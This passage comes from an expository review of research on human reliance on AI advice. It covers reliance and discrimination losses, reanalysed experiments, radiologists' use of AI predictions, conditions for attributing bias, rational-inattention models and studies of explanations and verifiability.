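Now suppose the doctor follows the AI in a random 75 per cent of disagreements. Her accuracy is 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.525. At that level of reliance, she would do best by following the AI in the first three groups, for an accuracy of (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.70. Her reliance loss is (0.75 − 0.70) / 0.20, or 25 per cent of the possible gain, and her discrimination loss is (0.70 − 0.525) / 0.20, or 87.5 per cent. The two losses add up to more than 100 per cent because she does worse than the baseline. Including the cases where she and the AI agree would not change these percentages, because those cases add the same amount to every score.

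The table compares her with doctors who behave differently.

| When the doctor follows the AI | Reliance level | Accuracy | Best at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 1 and 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Groups 1, 2 and 4 | 75% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 25% | 50% |
| Random 75% | 75% | 0.525 | 0.70 | 25% | 87.5% |
| Random 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 125% |
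| Always | 100% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 100% | 0 |

Even the doctor who always makes the best choice looks imperfect under outcome grading. She wrongly follows the AI in 10 per cent of disagreements and wrongly rejects it in 15 per cent. This gives her a relative AI reliance of 0.73 and a relative self-reliance of 0.78. Schemmer and colleagues treat 1 as the theoretical goal for both. The doctor who follows the AI at random 75 per cent of the time has a higher relative AI reliance than she does, at 0.75.

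Moving to the appropriate level of reliance can make someone less accurate if they can't choose cases well. If the doctor who follows the AI in a random 75 per cent of disagreements followed it in the appropriate 50 per cent instead, her accuracy would fall from 0.525 to 0.50. Unless she can choose better than at random, she does best by always following the AI. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, an intervention aimed at one loss will probably affect the other.

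The names of the losses can also mislead. The doctor who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss, but only because she accepts all the advice and so never has to choose which to accept. The doctor who follows it in groups 1, 2 and 4 has only one kind of mistake, accepting advice in group 4 that she should have rejected. Most people would call that over-reliance, yet two thirds of her shortfall is counted as discrimination loss. The reliance loss includes only the shortfall her extra acceptances would have caused in group 3, where they would have done the least harm.

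That makes reliance loss small whenever the person and the AI are almost equally likely to be right in some disagreements. If the AI were right 49 per cent of the time in group 3 instead of 40, a doctor at the 75 per cent level would have a reliance loss of about 3 per cent. For this reason, Guo and colleagues measure payoffs as well as the distance from the appropriate level. If the person and the AI are equally good in every disagreement, every reliance level gives the same payoff.

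Using payoffs also accounts for some errors being worse than others. If a missed case is five times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, a doctor should accept the AI's positive diagnosis even when it is only 40 per cent likely to be right.

### Three experiments reanalysed

To calculate the losses, researchers must estimate how likely the person and the AI were to be right in each case. When every case in the data is unique, as with radiographs, all the estimated probabilities are 0 or 1, so grading the strategy becomes the same as grading the outcome. Guo and colleagues treat the resulting benchmark as an upper estimate, and group similar cases to get a lower one. Their main results use the upper estimate, which exaggerates how much people could have gained by choosing better when to rely on the AI, but they report that the lower estimate supports the same conclusions.

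They first reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. Always following the AI would have beaten nearly every group's actual performance and nearly every group's constrained benchmark, Rᵐ. Even if people in those groups had chosen perfectly when to follow the AI, they would have done worse than by always following it, because they followed it too rarely.

The task also left little to gain from combining people's judgments with the AI's. The AI was right on 87 per cent of the reviews and unaided people on 51 per cent. If their mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them was right on about 94 per cent (1 − 0.13 × 0.49). An agent who always knew which to believe would then have scored only seven points higher than the AI alone. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

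They also found that people who saw a statement of the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw a heatmap, but a smaller discrimination loss. They suggest that the statement helped people recognise when the AI was better than they were, because it gave them information about how the AI's predictions relate to the truth. This is a little surprising, since the statement was the same for every review and could not identify the AI's errors. People may instead have learned from it how sure they needed to be before overruling the AI. The two groups' accuracies were only 2.1 points apart, a difference that looks large as a loss because the whole possible gain was so small.

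On the law-school admission questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but they still achieved only a small part of the possible gain over the baseline. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did over-rely on the AI, with or without explanations, but their reliance loss was very small. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, and no explanation significantly reduced either loss.

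Warning people that the AI makes mistakes might lower their reliance level, but correcting the level alone would have gained them little. Guo and colleagues recommend that designers use explanations that help people judge when the AI is likely to be right, rather than ones that describe only how it reached its answer, as LIME and SHAP do. Most of the loss from accepting the AI's advice in the wrong cases counts as discrimination loss, so the small gain from correcting the level does not show that accepting wrong advice was harmless.

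The third reanalysis concerns an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in which people read defendants' profiles and predicted whether each defendant would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's risk assessment from the start. Others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the assessment. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the two procedures.

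Guo and colleagues found that the baseline and the benchmark differed between the procedures, so equal accuracy did not mean equally good use of the information. People did better relative to what was possible when they decided first. Their reliance loss was lower, although discrimination loss was slightly higher. Deciding first therefore seems to have brought people closer to the appropriate level of reliance without helping them see when the AI was better than they were. In one sentence of an appendix, Guo and colleagues reverse the reliance loss result, but they also write there that all the appendix results agree with the main analysis.

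Participants gave both a probability of rearrest and a yes-or-no prediction. Guo and colleagues conclude that participants were better at giving probabilities, based partly on the probabilities' higher scores under the squared-distance rule. That comparison is unfair to the yes-or-no predictions, because someone who always answers "50 per cent" earns 0.75, while someone who answers yes or no by tossing a coin earns 0.50 on average. Better evidence is that people with the AI's help scored higher than unaided people on probabilities but not on yes-or-no predictions.

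### When people can combine two opinions

The probability task also shows a limit of the framework, which only allows a choice between the person's answer and the AI's. People who report a number can pick one in between, which may be better than either. Suppose a person puts the probability of rearrest at 0.2, the AI puts it at 0.8, and the true probability is 0.5. Under the squared-distance score, either answer has an expected score of 0.66, while 0.5 has an expected score of 0.75. A benchmark limited to the two original answers is then too low. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave extending the framework to continuous answers for future work. Multiple-choice questions raise a similar problem, because a person who sees that the AI disagrees may think again and choose a third answer.

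In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) avoid the restriction by comparing people's reported probabilities with those of a Bayesian. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of a Californian hospital. For each patient, the radiologists reported the probability of several abnormalities and said whether to treat or follow up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray and gave no explanations. Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

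The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the abnormality above one without it, was 0.85. An optimal combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own had an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions contained information that the AI's did not. Much of this information may have come from the clinical history, which the AI had not seen. When radiologists received the history, their average distance from the expert standard fell by 4 per cent.

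Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, even though their reported probabilities moved about 18 per cent closer to the AI's. The average effect was roughly zero because gains and losses offset each other. Confident predictions that an abnormality was absent improved accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading, but reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that nothing was wrong. A Bayesian with correct beliefs would not make worse decisions, on average, after seeing an uncertain prediction.

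To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how they revised their beliefs:

log posterior odds = b × (log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own information)

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the prediction points towards the abnormality. For a Bayesian, both weights are 1, and the likelihood ratio includes only what the prediction adds to the radiologist's own information. Agarwal and colleagues could estimate the model because some radiologists read the same cases with and without the AI. In one version of the experiment, the two readings were at least two weeks apart. The radiologists' unaided reports showed what they believed before seeing the AI's prediction.

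In the best-fitting model, the radiologists differed from the Bayesian in two ways. They gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

Replacing the two specialists in the earlier example with a radiologist and an AI shows how these errors interact. The odds of disease should be 4 to 1 if the AI has only detected what the radiologist has already seen, and 16 to 1 if its evidence is independent. If she treats every prediction as independent but gives it half the proper weight (b = 0.5), she arrives at 4 × √4 = 8 to 1 in both cases. That is too high when the AI repeats what she knows and too low when it adds something new. Changing the weight would correct one mistake but make the other worse, so she has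 to learn to tell the two situations apart.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that automation neglect, which means giving the AI too little weight, could never make the AI's help harmful on its own. A radiologist who makes only this error still moves in the right direction, and whenever she changes her decision, the Bayesian would have changed it too. But if she treats her own reading and the AI's as independent, she can move past the Bayesian's answer and abandon a correct decision.

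Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should handle each case, accounting for the cost of radiologists' time. Given the mistakes radiologists make in combining the AI's prediction with their own information, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the prediction. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who does see it. The researchers leave open whether radiologists reason incorrectly about the evidence or reason correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI's predictions relate to their own.

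## When a shortfall may be called a bias

Whether the radiologists were biased or only uninformed depends on the question that Agarwal and colleagues left open. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that most experiments on AI advice report flaws in people's decisions without being able to make this distinction. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

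- A bias is a departure from the best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given the available information.
- A best response exists only relative to a decision problem, with its information, actions and payoffs.
- Researchers may therefore attribute a shortfall to bias only if they gave participants enough information for a rational agent to find the best response.

On this definition, as in strategy-graded reliance, a bad outcome is not evidence of a bias. The definition also excludes a common statistical use of the word. If people overestimate the risk of a delay by ten points on average, a statistician would call their estimates biased regardless of what information they had. Hullman and colleagues use "bias" to mean a flaw in how people decide, and a systematic error may instead come from missing information.

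To meet the condition, researchers have to tell participants the possible states, the available actions, how each action will be scored, and enough about the joint distribution to work out how likely each state is. They can display that probability directly. They can also show participants a sample of past cases, but the right benchmark is then an agent who has learned from the same sample. Feedback after each decision works too, but participants learn so little from one case that the experiment needs many.

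Savage's rational agent uses its own probabilities if nobody supplies any, so even in a vague experiment each person has a best response to their own beliefs. But the experiment lacks a best response that is the same for everyone and that the researchers can calculate. If one participant guesses that 10 per cent of flights are delayed and another guesses 40, both may act sensibly on the same signal and still choose differently. Researchers who calculate the benchmark from a true rate of 25 per cent will then count some sensible choices as errors. In a blog post, Jessica Hullman calls this variation "heterogeneity by design". She rejects the defence that vagueness makes an experiment more realistic, because people's guesses in an experiment may not resemble their beliefs outside it.

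Researchers can detect some errors without a benchmark. If they randomly assign people to two descriptions that mean the same thing, rational participants should behave alike on average, whatever their private guesses. Lai and Tan told participants in two different ways that the AI was 50 per cent accurate, and the two wordings had different effects. If that difference was not due to chance, some participants did not respond rationally. The condition is therefore too strict for biases of this kind, but most claims that people rely on AI too much or too little depend on a benchmark.

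Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show an effect without meeting the condition. If people with an AI's help are more accurate than people without it, the help improved accuracy, even if no participant knew the base rate or the scoring rule. The gain from heatmaps in the hotel-review experiment, for example, is valid whatever the participants knew. But the researchers cannot conclude that the people without the AI decided badly, because the scoring depends on information the researchers never gave them.

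### Four sources of loss

Reliance loss and discrimination loss describe how people's use of an AI falls short, but not why. When an experiment meets the condition, Hullman and colleagues can divide the reasons into four, one for each step a rational agent takes: starting from a prior, reading the signal, updating on it and choosing an action. The table applies them to the diagnosis example, where the benchmark is 0.775, with the doctor making one kind of error at a time.

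| Source | What goes wrong | The doctor's error | Her accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior loss | Her starting beliefs differ from those behind the benchmark | She thinks 30 per cent of patients have the condition, when 52.5 per cent do | 0.675 |
| Receiver loss | She does not extract the information in the signal | She misreads the first test one time in five | 0.665 |
| Updating loss | She revises her beliefs incorrectly | She moves only a tenth of the way from the base rate to the correct probability | 0.725 |
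| Optimisation loss | She does not take the best action under her beliefs | She picks the worse diagnosis one time in five | 0.665 |

The doctor with the wrong prior reads and weighs the tests correctly. But when only the first test is positive, she puts the probability of the condition at just 0.475 and rules it out, although 70 per cent of patients with those results have it.

A fifth possibility is that the person misunderstood the task, perhaps by assuming that a missed case is penalized more than a false alarm. Such a misunderstanding can look like any of the four losses. Any test for a particular bias therefore also tests whether participants understood the instructions.

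Explanations could reduce some of these losses more easily than others. Guo and colleagues think an explanation can help the misinformed agent, which suffers from receiver loss, and the misoptimising agent, which suffers from optimisation loss. Feature weights do little to reduce prior loss, because they do not show how common the condition is or how often the AI is correct. An explanation would have to state such facts. Feature weights also leave the doctor to calculate the probability of the condition from everything on the screen. Updating loss would disappear if the display gave her that probability.

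Decisions alone may not show which loss occurred. The doctor who misreads the first test and the doctor who slips when choosing a diagnosis can both go against that test in a random fifth of cases, producing the same pattern of diagnoses. Asking each doctor what the first test showed would distinguish the two.

Wu and colleagues separate two broader losses by giving people's decisions to a rational agent, the same step that measures complementary value. Their "belief loss" is the gap between the benchmark and this agent's payoff, and it comes from information that did not affect the decisions. Optimisation loss, in a wider sense that includes faulty updating, is the gap between the agent's payoff and the person's.

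How the shortfall divides between belief loss and optimisation loss depends on what people report. The doctor with the wrong prior says "no condition" for three of the four combinations of results. An agent who sees only her diagnoses can do no better than 0.675, so her whole shortfall counts as belief loss, although she read both tests correctly. If she reports probabilities, she gives a different one for each combination, so the agent can work out both test results and reach 0.775. Her whole shortfall then counts as optimisation loss. Hullman and colleagues recommend asking for beliefs as well as actions partly because a wider range of answers is more informative.

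### The flight-booking experiment

To show how a claim of bias can fail, Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which 500 people each decide whether to book 20 flights. The screen shows a flight's details, an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and "the model's confidence in its prediction", from 50 to 100 per cent. Some participants also see a LIME-style explanation. All participants know that the AI is 80 per cent accurate on these flights. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents for each delayed flight they book and each punctual one they don't. Nobody tells them how common delays are, and they receive no feedback. Participants who see explanations follow wrong advice more often, and the hypothetical researchers conclude that explanations promote over-reliance.

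The participants know the states, actions and payoffs, but they cannot work out how likely a flight is to be delayed. The confidence figure seems to give this probability, but the screen does not show whether the figure applies to this particular prediction or to all predictions made with the same confidence. Suppose that among 100 flights with a confidence of 70 per cent, the AI predicts 20 delays and its predictions are correct for 70 of the flights. The table shows two ways this could happen.

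| Delayed flights | Correct "delayed" predictions | Correct "on time" predictions | Best response to "delayed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 of 100 | 6 of 20 | 64 of 80 | Book |
| 34 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 58 of 80 | Do not book |

If 22 flights are delayed, a flight that the AI predicts will be late is 70 per cent likely to be on time, so people who follow the AI over-rely on it. If 34 are delayed, following the AI is correct. Participants see the same screen in both cases. They could work out which case applied if they knew how common delays were among these flights and how often the AI predicted them, but they know neither, so "over-reliance" is undefined.

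Hullman and colleagues describe the figure as the probability that the AI is right given the flight's features, and object that it is not also conditional on the prediction. Taken literally, this objection fails because the prediction is a function of the features, so a probability conditional on all the features already accounts for it. The objection holds for a score that is accurate only on average across flights with the same score, which is all that their own definition of calibration requires. In either case, the wording leaves participants unsure what the figure means.

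Researchers can fix this by showing participants the probability that the AI is right given both the features and the prediction, and telling them that this is what the number means. With 22 delays, the screen would show "delayed" with a probability of only 30 per cent. Participants would then not need to know how common delays are, and Hullman and colleagues think telling them might cause confusion. Researchers could instead keep the vaguer score and show participants enough past flights to learn how it relates to delays.

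The repair also affects what researchers can learn from the experiment. If the new figure is never below 50 per cent and both errors are equally bad, the best response is to follow the AI on every flight. Nobody could then over-rely on it, even by following a prediction that turned out to be wrong. To study over-reliance, researchers need cases in which a rational agent would overrule the AI. The traveller's original payoffs create such cases, because booking is best only when the chance of a delay is below about 36 per cent. A participant should then pass up a flight that the AI calls punctual with a probability of 60 per cent, since the chance of a delay is 40 per cent.

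An experiment can meet the condition and still be pointless. In another imaginary study, participants see election forecasts and decide whether to vote, earning 25 cents whenever their candidate wins a simulated election. Voting costs nothing and does not affect the result, though the instructions leave this unclear, so neither choice is better. If the study charged 25 cents for a vote and explained the simulation, the best response would be never to vote, but the experiment would then measure only how many participants were confused.

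### When payment and analysis use different rules

Researchers often pay participants by one scoring rule and judge them by another. Suppose participants earn the traveller's original payoffs but the researchers report their accuracy. Three kinds of flight are equally common, and their chances of delay are 10, 40 and 70 per cent respectively.

| Flights the participant books | Average payoff | Accuracy |
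|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent risk only | 0.26 | 0.667 |
| 10 and 40 per cent risk | 0.22 | 0.733 |

A participant who does exactly what the payoffs reward appears almost seven points less accurate than she could have been. If the AI predicts that the flights with a 40 per cent risk will be on time, she also appears to rely on it too little. The mismatch between accuracy and payoffs can also reverse a comparison between displays. If one display leads people to book only the safest flights and a second leads them to book the middling ones too, the researchers will recommend the second, even though it loses people money.

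A flat fee is an extreme case because every answer earns the same, so none counts as a mistake. Many people will still try to answer correctly, but they may disagree about which errors matter most. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend giving participants a scoring rule even if their pay does not depend on it.

Researchers can avoid the problem by asking participants for probabilities and rewarding their answers with a strictly proper scoring rule. They can then work out the best action for each reported belief under any payoffs. This works only if participants understand that honest answers earn the highest expected reward.

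### How often experiments meet the condition

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies drawn at random from a survey of experiments on AI-assisted decisions. The survey covered 2018 to 2021, though the sample includes a few older papers. Seven studies had no true answer to score people against, for instance because the study concerned perceptions of fairness. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

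| Did participants have enough information to find the best response? | Studies |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Yes, in some conditions | 3 |
| No | 25 |
| Unclear from the paper | 4 |

Ten of the 39 studies therefore met the condition for at least some participants. The paper's figure of over 70 per cent for studies that failed to meet it includes the four unclear studies; the clear failures alone make up 64 per cent of the 39. Fourteen studies paid everyone a flat fee. Only seven used the same scoring rule for payment and analysis, and only four of those also gave participants enough information in every condition.

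The sample includes two of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Hullman and colleagues judged that Lai and Tan had given participants enough information in some conditions, and that Bansal and colleagues had done so in all of theirs but had used one rule for payment and another for analysis. Bansal and colleagues paid bonuses for very high accuracy, which gave people a reason to risk overruling the AI, and a comparison of average accuracy ignores that incentive.

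Even studies that gave enough information had other problems. Some gave it to one group but not another, then compared the groups as though they had faced the same task. Others told participants how accurate the AI was on test data but showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. Researchers also tended to compare people with a perfect score, which even a rational agent might not have been able to reach.

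The exact counts depend on judgement. Two of the researchers divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, and their first draft reported 6 of 35 studies instead of 10 of 39. They also treated a flat fee as the scoring rule even when the instructions asked people to be accurate. This increases the number of mismatched rules but does not reduce the number of studies with enough information, because they counted a flat fee as an unambiguous rule.

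Later reviews provide little evidence that practice has improved. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed payment in 97 studies that recruited crowd workers, with a search that ended in November 2023. Fifty-two mentioned a bonus, and bonuses that depended on performance were most often based on accuracy. Only five discussed how they had explained the payment scheme to participants. One of these told participants that honest estimates of risk would pay best and tested whether they had understood. Another told participants that at least the top half would receive a bonus, then paid it to everyone. Many of the 97 studies date from the same years as the sample of 46, and the review did not record whether each study's payment rule matched its analysis.

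The 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed are more recent, mostly from 2023 to 2025. Twenty asked participants for their own answer before showing the AI's. But the review does not record what participants knew about base rates, payoffs or the AI's reliability, so it cannot show whether more experiments now meet the condition.

### People who bring their own knowledge

Hullman and colleagues defend the condition even for experts. A doctor already has a good idea of how common a disease is, and a frequent flyer may know more about delays than any instructions could convey. But researchers who depend on such knowledge, they argue, are testing whether people's beliefs match the data set as well as how people use the information provided. For example, the doctor with the wrong prior may come from a hospital where 30 per cent of such patients have the disease. Her diagnoses would be the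 best possible there, and they look biased only because the experiment uses patients from somewhere else.

Their answer is to make the person's knowledge part of the decision problem. Researchers ask for an unaided judgement before showing the AI's prediction, and treat that judgement as an additional signal. The task becomes a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, as in the work of Guo and colleagues on reliance. The benchmark then includes the person's knowledge to the extent that it affects their first answer. Most recent studies of appropriate reliance already collect these unaided judgements.

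This gives the rational agent the expert's knowledge, but the expert still lacks some of what the agent knows. The agent knows how likely the expert and the AI each are to be right in every kind of case. An expert who has never worked with the AI does not know this, and she may not know her own record either. In the hotel-review experiment, only some participants learned how accurate the AI was. The losses that Guo and colleagues calculated for the others are real losses of payoff, and they show how much those participants could have gained by using the AI better. But under the sufficient-information condition, these losses are not evidence of bias.

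The radiologists' neglect of the AI would not count as a bias either if they had no chance to learn how its predictions related to their own. Researchers would first have to show them enough past cases, each with the AI's prediction, the radiologist's own reading and the correct diagnosis.

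## Standards for people whose attention is limited

A doctor may know exactly how two tests relate to a condition and still follow the AI without looking at the results, because reading a file takes time. The rational agent needs no time or effort to read, so the benchmark counts everything the doctor misses by not reading as a loss. Economists and psychologists have developed other standards, which subtract the effort of making a choice from its benefit.

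### Putting a price on reading

In the diagnosis example, always following the AI gives the correct diagnosis for 72.5 per cent of patients, and reading both tests raises this to 77.5 per cent. If a correct diagnosis is worth 1, reading adds 0.05 per patient. A doctor who values the effort saved by not reading at more than 0.05 per patient therefore does best to follow the AI. She would give up one correct diagnosis to avoid reading twenty patients' files, which is easier to defend if she spends the time on other patients.

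She can save some effort by opening the file only when the AI predicts "condition". When it predicts "no condition", both tests are negative, so the file cannot change her mind. She then reads three files in four and still gains the whole 0.05, so reading is worthwhile if the effort per file is at most 0.05 / 0.75 = 0.067.

An explanation that names the main test provides the same gain, perhaps for less effort. Suppose the effort of reading it reduces the payoff by 0.01. The table shows the accuracy of a doctor who always chooses the strategy with the highest payoff after subtracting effort, with that payoff in brackets.

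| Cost of opening a file | No AI | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.775 (0.755) | 0.775 (0.760) | 0.775 (0.768) |
| 0.10 | 0.775 (0.675) | 0.725 (0.725) | 0.775 (0.768) |
| 0.30 | 0.525 (0.525) | 0.725 (0.725) | 0.775 (0.768) |

When opening files takes little effort, the explanation saves a little of it but does not change her accuracy, because she would have read the tests anyway. When the effort is 0.10 or more, the explanation makes her five points more accurate. Without it, she falls 0.05 short of the benchmark that assumes opening files takes no effort, although she is making the best choice available to her.

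When opening a file takes 0.10 in effort, the AI's prediction on its own makes her less accurate than she was with no AI, because it is no longer worth the effort to open every file as she did before. She is still better off overall, because she saves 0.10 in effort and loses only 0.05 in accuracy.

### Bounded rationality and rational inattention

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a standard of rationality has to account for people's limited mental resources and the environment they act in. He called this *bounded rationality*. In his view, people often stop searching once they find an option that is good enough. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed a more exact standard, *resource rationality*. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (Wesslen, Markant and colleagues, 2020) describes the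 approach as first working out the ideal solution to a problem, then asking which mental procedure comes closest to it given the time and computation available. By this standard, a bias may be the best possible compromise between accuracy and effort.

*Rational inattention*, which began with the economist Christopher Sims, applies the same idea to information. People choose what to find out as well as what to do, and they maximise

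E[S(a, θ)] − λ · (H(p) − E[H(q)])

where p is the belief before gathering information, q the belief afterwards, H a measure of uncertainty and λ the price of reducing it. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H(q) = −Σ q(θ) log q(θ), which is zero when one state is certain and highest when all states are equally likely.

In the diagnosis example, the AI's prediction lowers the doctor's average uncertainty from 0.998 to 0.806 bits. Reading both tests would lower it further, to 0.698, and learning only the name of the main test would lower it to 0.721. Her accuracy is 0.775 in both of these cases, so if each additional bit takes more of her attention, she should learn only the name. By reading both tests, she would also learn whether both were positive or just the first, but that never changes the diagnosis.

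Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed that, with entropy costs, the best strategy has a simple form:

Pr(a | θ) = p(a) e^(S(a, θ)/λ) / Σ over b of p(b) e^(S(b, θ)/λ)

Here p(a) is how often the person takes action a overall. Better actions are more likely but never certain, much as with the misoptimising agent that follows a softmax rule. An occasional wrong diagnosis may therefore be a slip or the result of a sensible decision not to spend more attention on reducing uncertainty.

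The theory also suggests that an AI that doesn't improve people's accuracy may still save them effort. Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely, a correct one is worth 1, and the doctor can gather any evidence she likes, with effort equal to λ = 0.5 times the reduction in entropy (in natural logarithms). She does best to investigate until she is e² / (1 + e²) = 88 per cent sure of one diagnosis. If an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time now advises her, she starts out 80 per cent sure instead of 50, but she still stops at 88. Her accuracy is the same as before, but her effort falls from 0.164 to 0.068, which an experiment that recorded only accuracy would miss.

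A simpler signal can also be better than a richer one when processing signals takes effort. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares AI systems that report plain probabilities with systems whose training already reflects the user's priorities. Under his conditions, plain probabilities are at least as good for users who can apply the right threshold without effort. For users who find probabilities hard to use, systems trained on their priorities can be better. For example, if a missed case is five times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, a screen that displays "treat" saves the doctor from having to compare a probability of 0.2 with a threshold of one in six. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which assumes that the decision-maker processes signals without effort.

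### Advice that stops people from looking

In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) used rational inattention to study people who receive AI advice and then decide how much more information to gather. They judge the final decision by its payoff without subtracting the effort of reaching it, because a hospital can usually observe outcomes but not how hard a doctor worked for them. The doctor maximises the payoff minus her effort, so she and the hospital can disagree about whether the AI helped.

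Their first result is that AI advice never lowers the expected payoff of the final decision, whatever the actions and payoffs, if there are only two possible states and information costs as much as the uncertainty it removes. The doctor in the table above also faces two states, yet at a cost of 0.10 the prediction lowers her accuracy. The theorem does not apply to her because she must either read the whole file at a fixed cost or not read it at all, while the doctor in the theorem can gather as much or as little evidence as she likes. Real information often comes in fixed amounts, such as the result of a biopsy or a phone call, so the guarantee may not hold in practice.

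When patients can be in one of three states, AI advice can make a doctor's decisions worse even if she can gather as much evidence as she likes. In an example from the paper, 30 per cent of patients are at low risk, and treating them is worth 1. Another 10 per cent are severely ill, and treating them is worth 3. The other 60 per cent have a contraindication that makes treatment dangerous, and treating them is worth −3. Withholding treatment is always worth 0. Without an AI, the doctor's decisions are worth 0.364, and the effort of investigating takes away 0.244 on average, leaving a payoff of 0.120. An AI then identifies every severely ill patient with certainty. The doctor treats only those patients and investigates nobody, so her decisions are worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300, which is 17.6 per cent less than before. Her payoff after effort still rises to 0.300, because she no longer spends any effort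 on investigating.

Severely ill patients can contribute at most 0.300, so at least 0.064 of the original payoff came from treating patients at low risk. The doctor had found some of these low-risk patients while looking for anyone worth treating. Once the AI has identified the severe cases, finding low-risk patients is not enough to justify the search.

Chen, Lin and Huang also prove that making advice easier to interpret can lower the quality of decisions. A doctor who finds the advice too hard to interpret ignores it and investigates for herself, but if it becomes easy to interpret, she may use it and stop investigating. An explanation could have this effect even if it is accurate and she understands it perfectly. More informative advice does not always help either, because it may discourage her from investigating before the advice is good enough to replace her own investigation.

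Advice cannot do harm in their model when the task is to classify cases, every correct answer is worth the same, and information has an entropy cost. Most experiments on AI advice score simple accuracy, so they may miss the harm. The researchers recommend recording whether people order tests, search and check records after seeing advice, as well as their final decisions. Their results are mathematical and do not show how often real advice does harm.

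### Mazes that are easy or hard to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested whether people weigh effort against reward when deciding whether to check an AI. They suspected that explanations had often failed in earlier experiments because checking them was as much work as doing the task. For instance, an AI that estimates the calories in a meal might list the calories in each ingredient, but guessing those is no easier than guessing the total.

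Across five studies, 731 people worked on mazes with four exits, only one of which could be reached. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80 per cent, close to the 83.5 per cent that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. In most studies, participants practised first alone and then with the AI, and they learned the right answers during practice. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

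People accepted more wrong suggestions on 25-by-25 mazes than on 10-by-10 mazes when no path was highlighted. Highlighting the path made no clear difference at either size. On 50-by-50 mazes, which were the hardest to solve alone, highlighting reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy.

The format of the explanation mattered too. Some participants read the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") instead of seeing it drawn on the maze. A rational agent would do equally well with either, but people accepted more wrong suggestions with the written directions than with the drawn path, and about as many as with no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the display turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

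In another study, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer on the hardest mazes, and they accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions at the higher rate. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the mazes, checking its suggestions perfectly would have added an average of 0.25 cents per maze at the lower rate and 12.5 cents at the higher one.

These studies are good evidence that over-reliance depends partly on effort and reward. However, their explanations were unusually likely to help, because every wrong suggestion came with a path that visibly broke the rules. Anyone who followed the path to the end could be sure whether the AI was right, which isn't possible with feature weights for a medical diagnosis.

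### Does an explanation have to let people verify the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They compare this to problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it can take an enormous search to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once. A maze is much easier for a computer to solve, but a person still finds it easier to follow a given path than to search for one.

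Whether a reader can use an explanation to verify an AI's answer depends on the question as well as the explanation's format. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. If it calls a film review positive and highlights several words of praise, the reader still has to check whether the reviewer ends by condemning the film. Even a path drawn through a maze can only confirm that the exit is reachable. If the path crosses a wall, there may still be another route to the exit.

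To support their claim, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments, including the maze studies.

| Did the explanation permit verification? | Did people with the AI beat both people and AI alone? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but also without the explanation | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The successes and failures differ as much in their tasks as in their explanations. The five successes involved mazes or answering questions, while many of the failures involved predicting outcomes that no explanation could make certain, such as rearrest, income or prices. Beating both people and AI is also a demanding test. The heatmaps in the hotel-review experiment raised people's accuracy by about ten points, but they count as a failure because the AI alone did better still.

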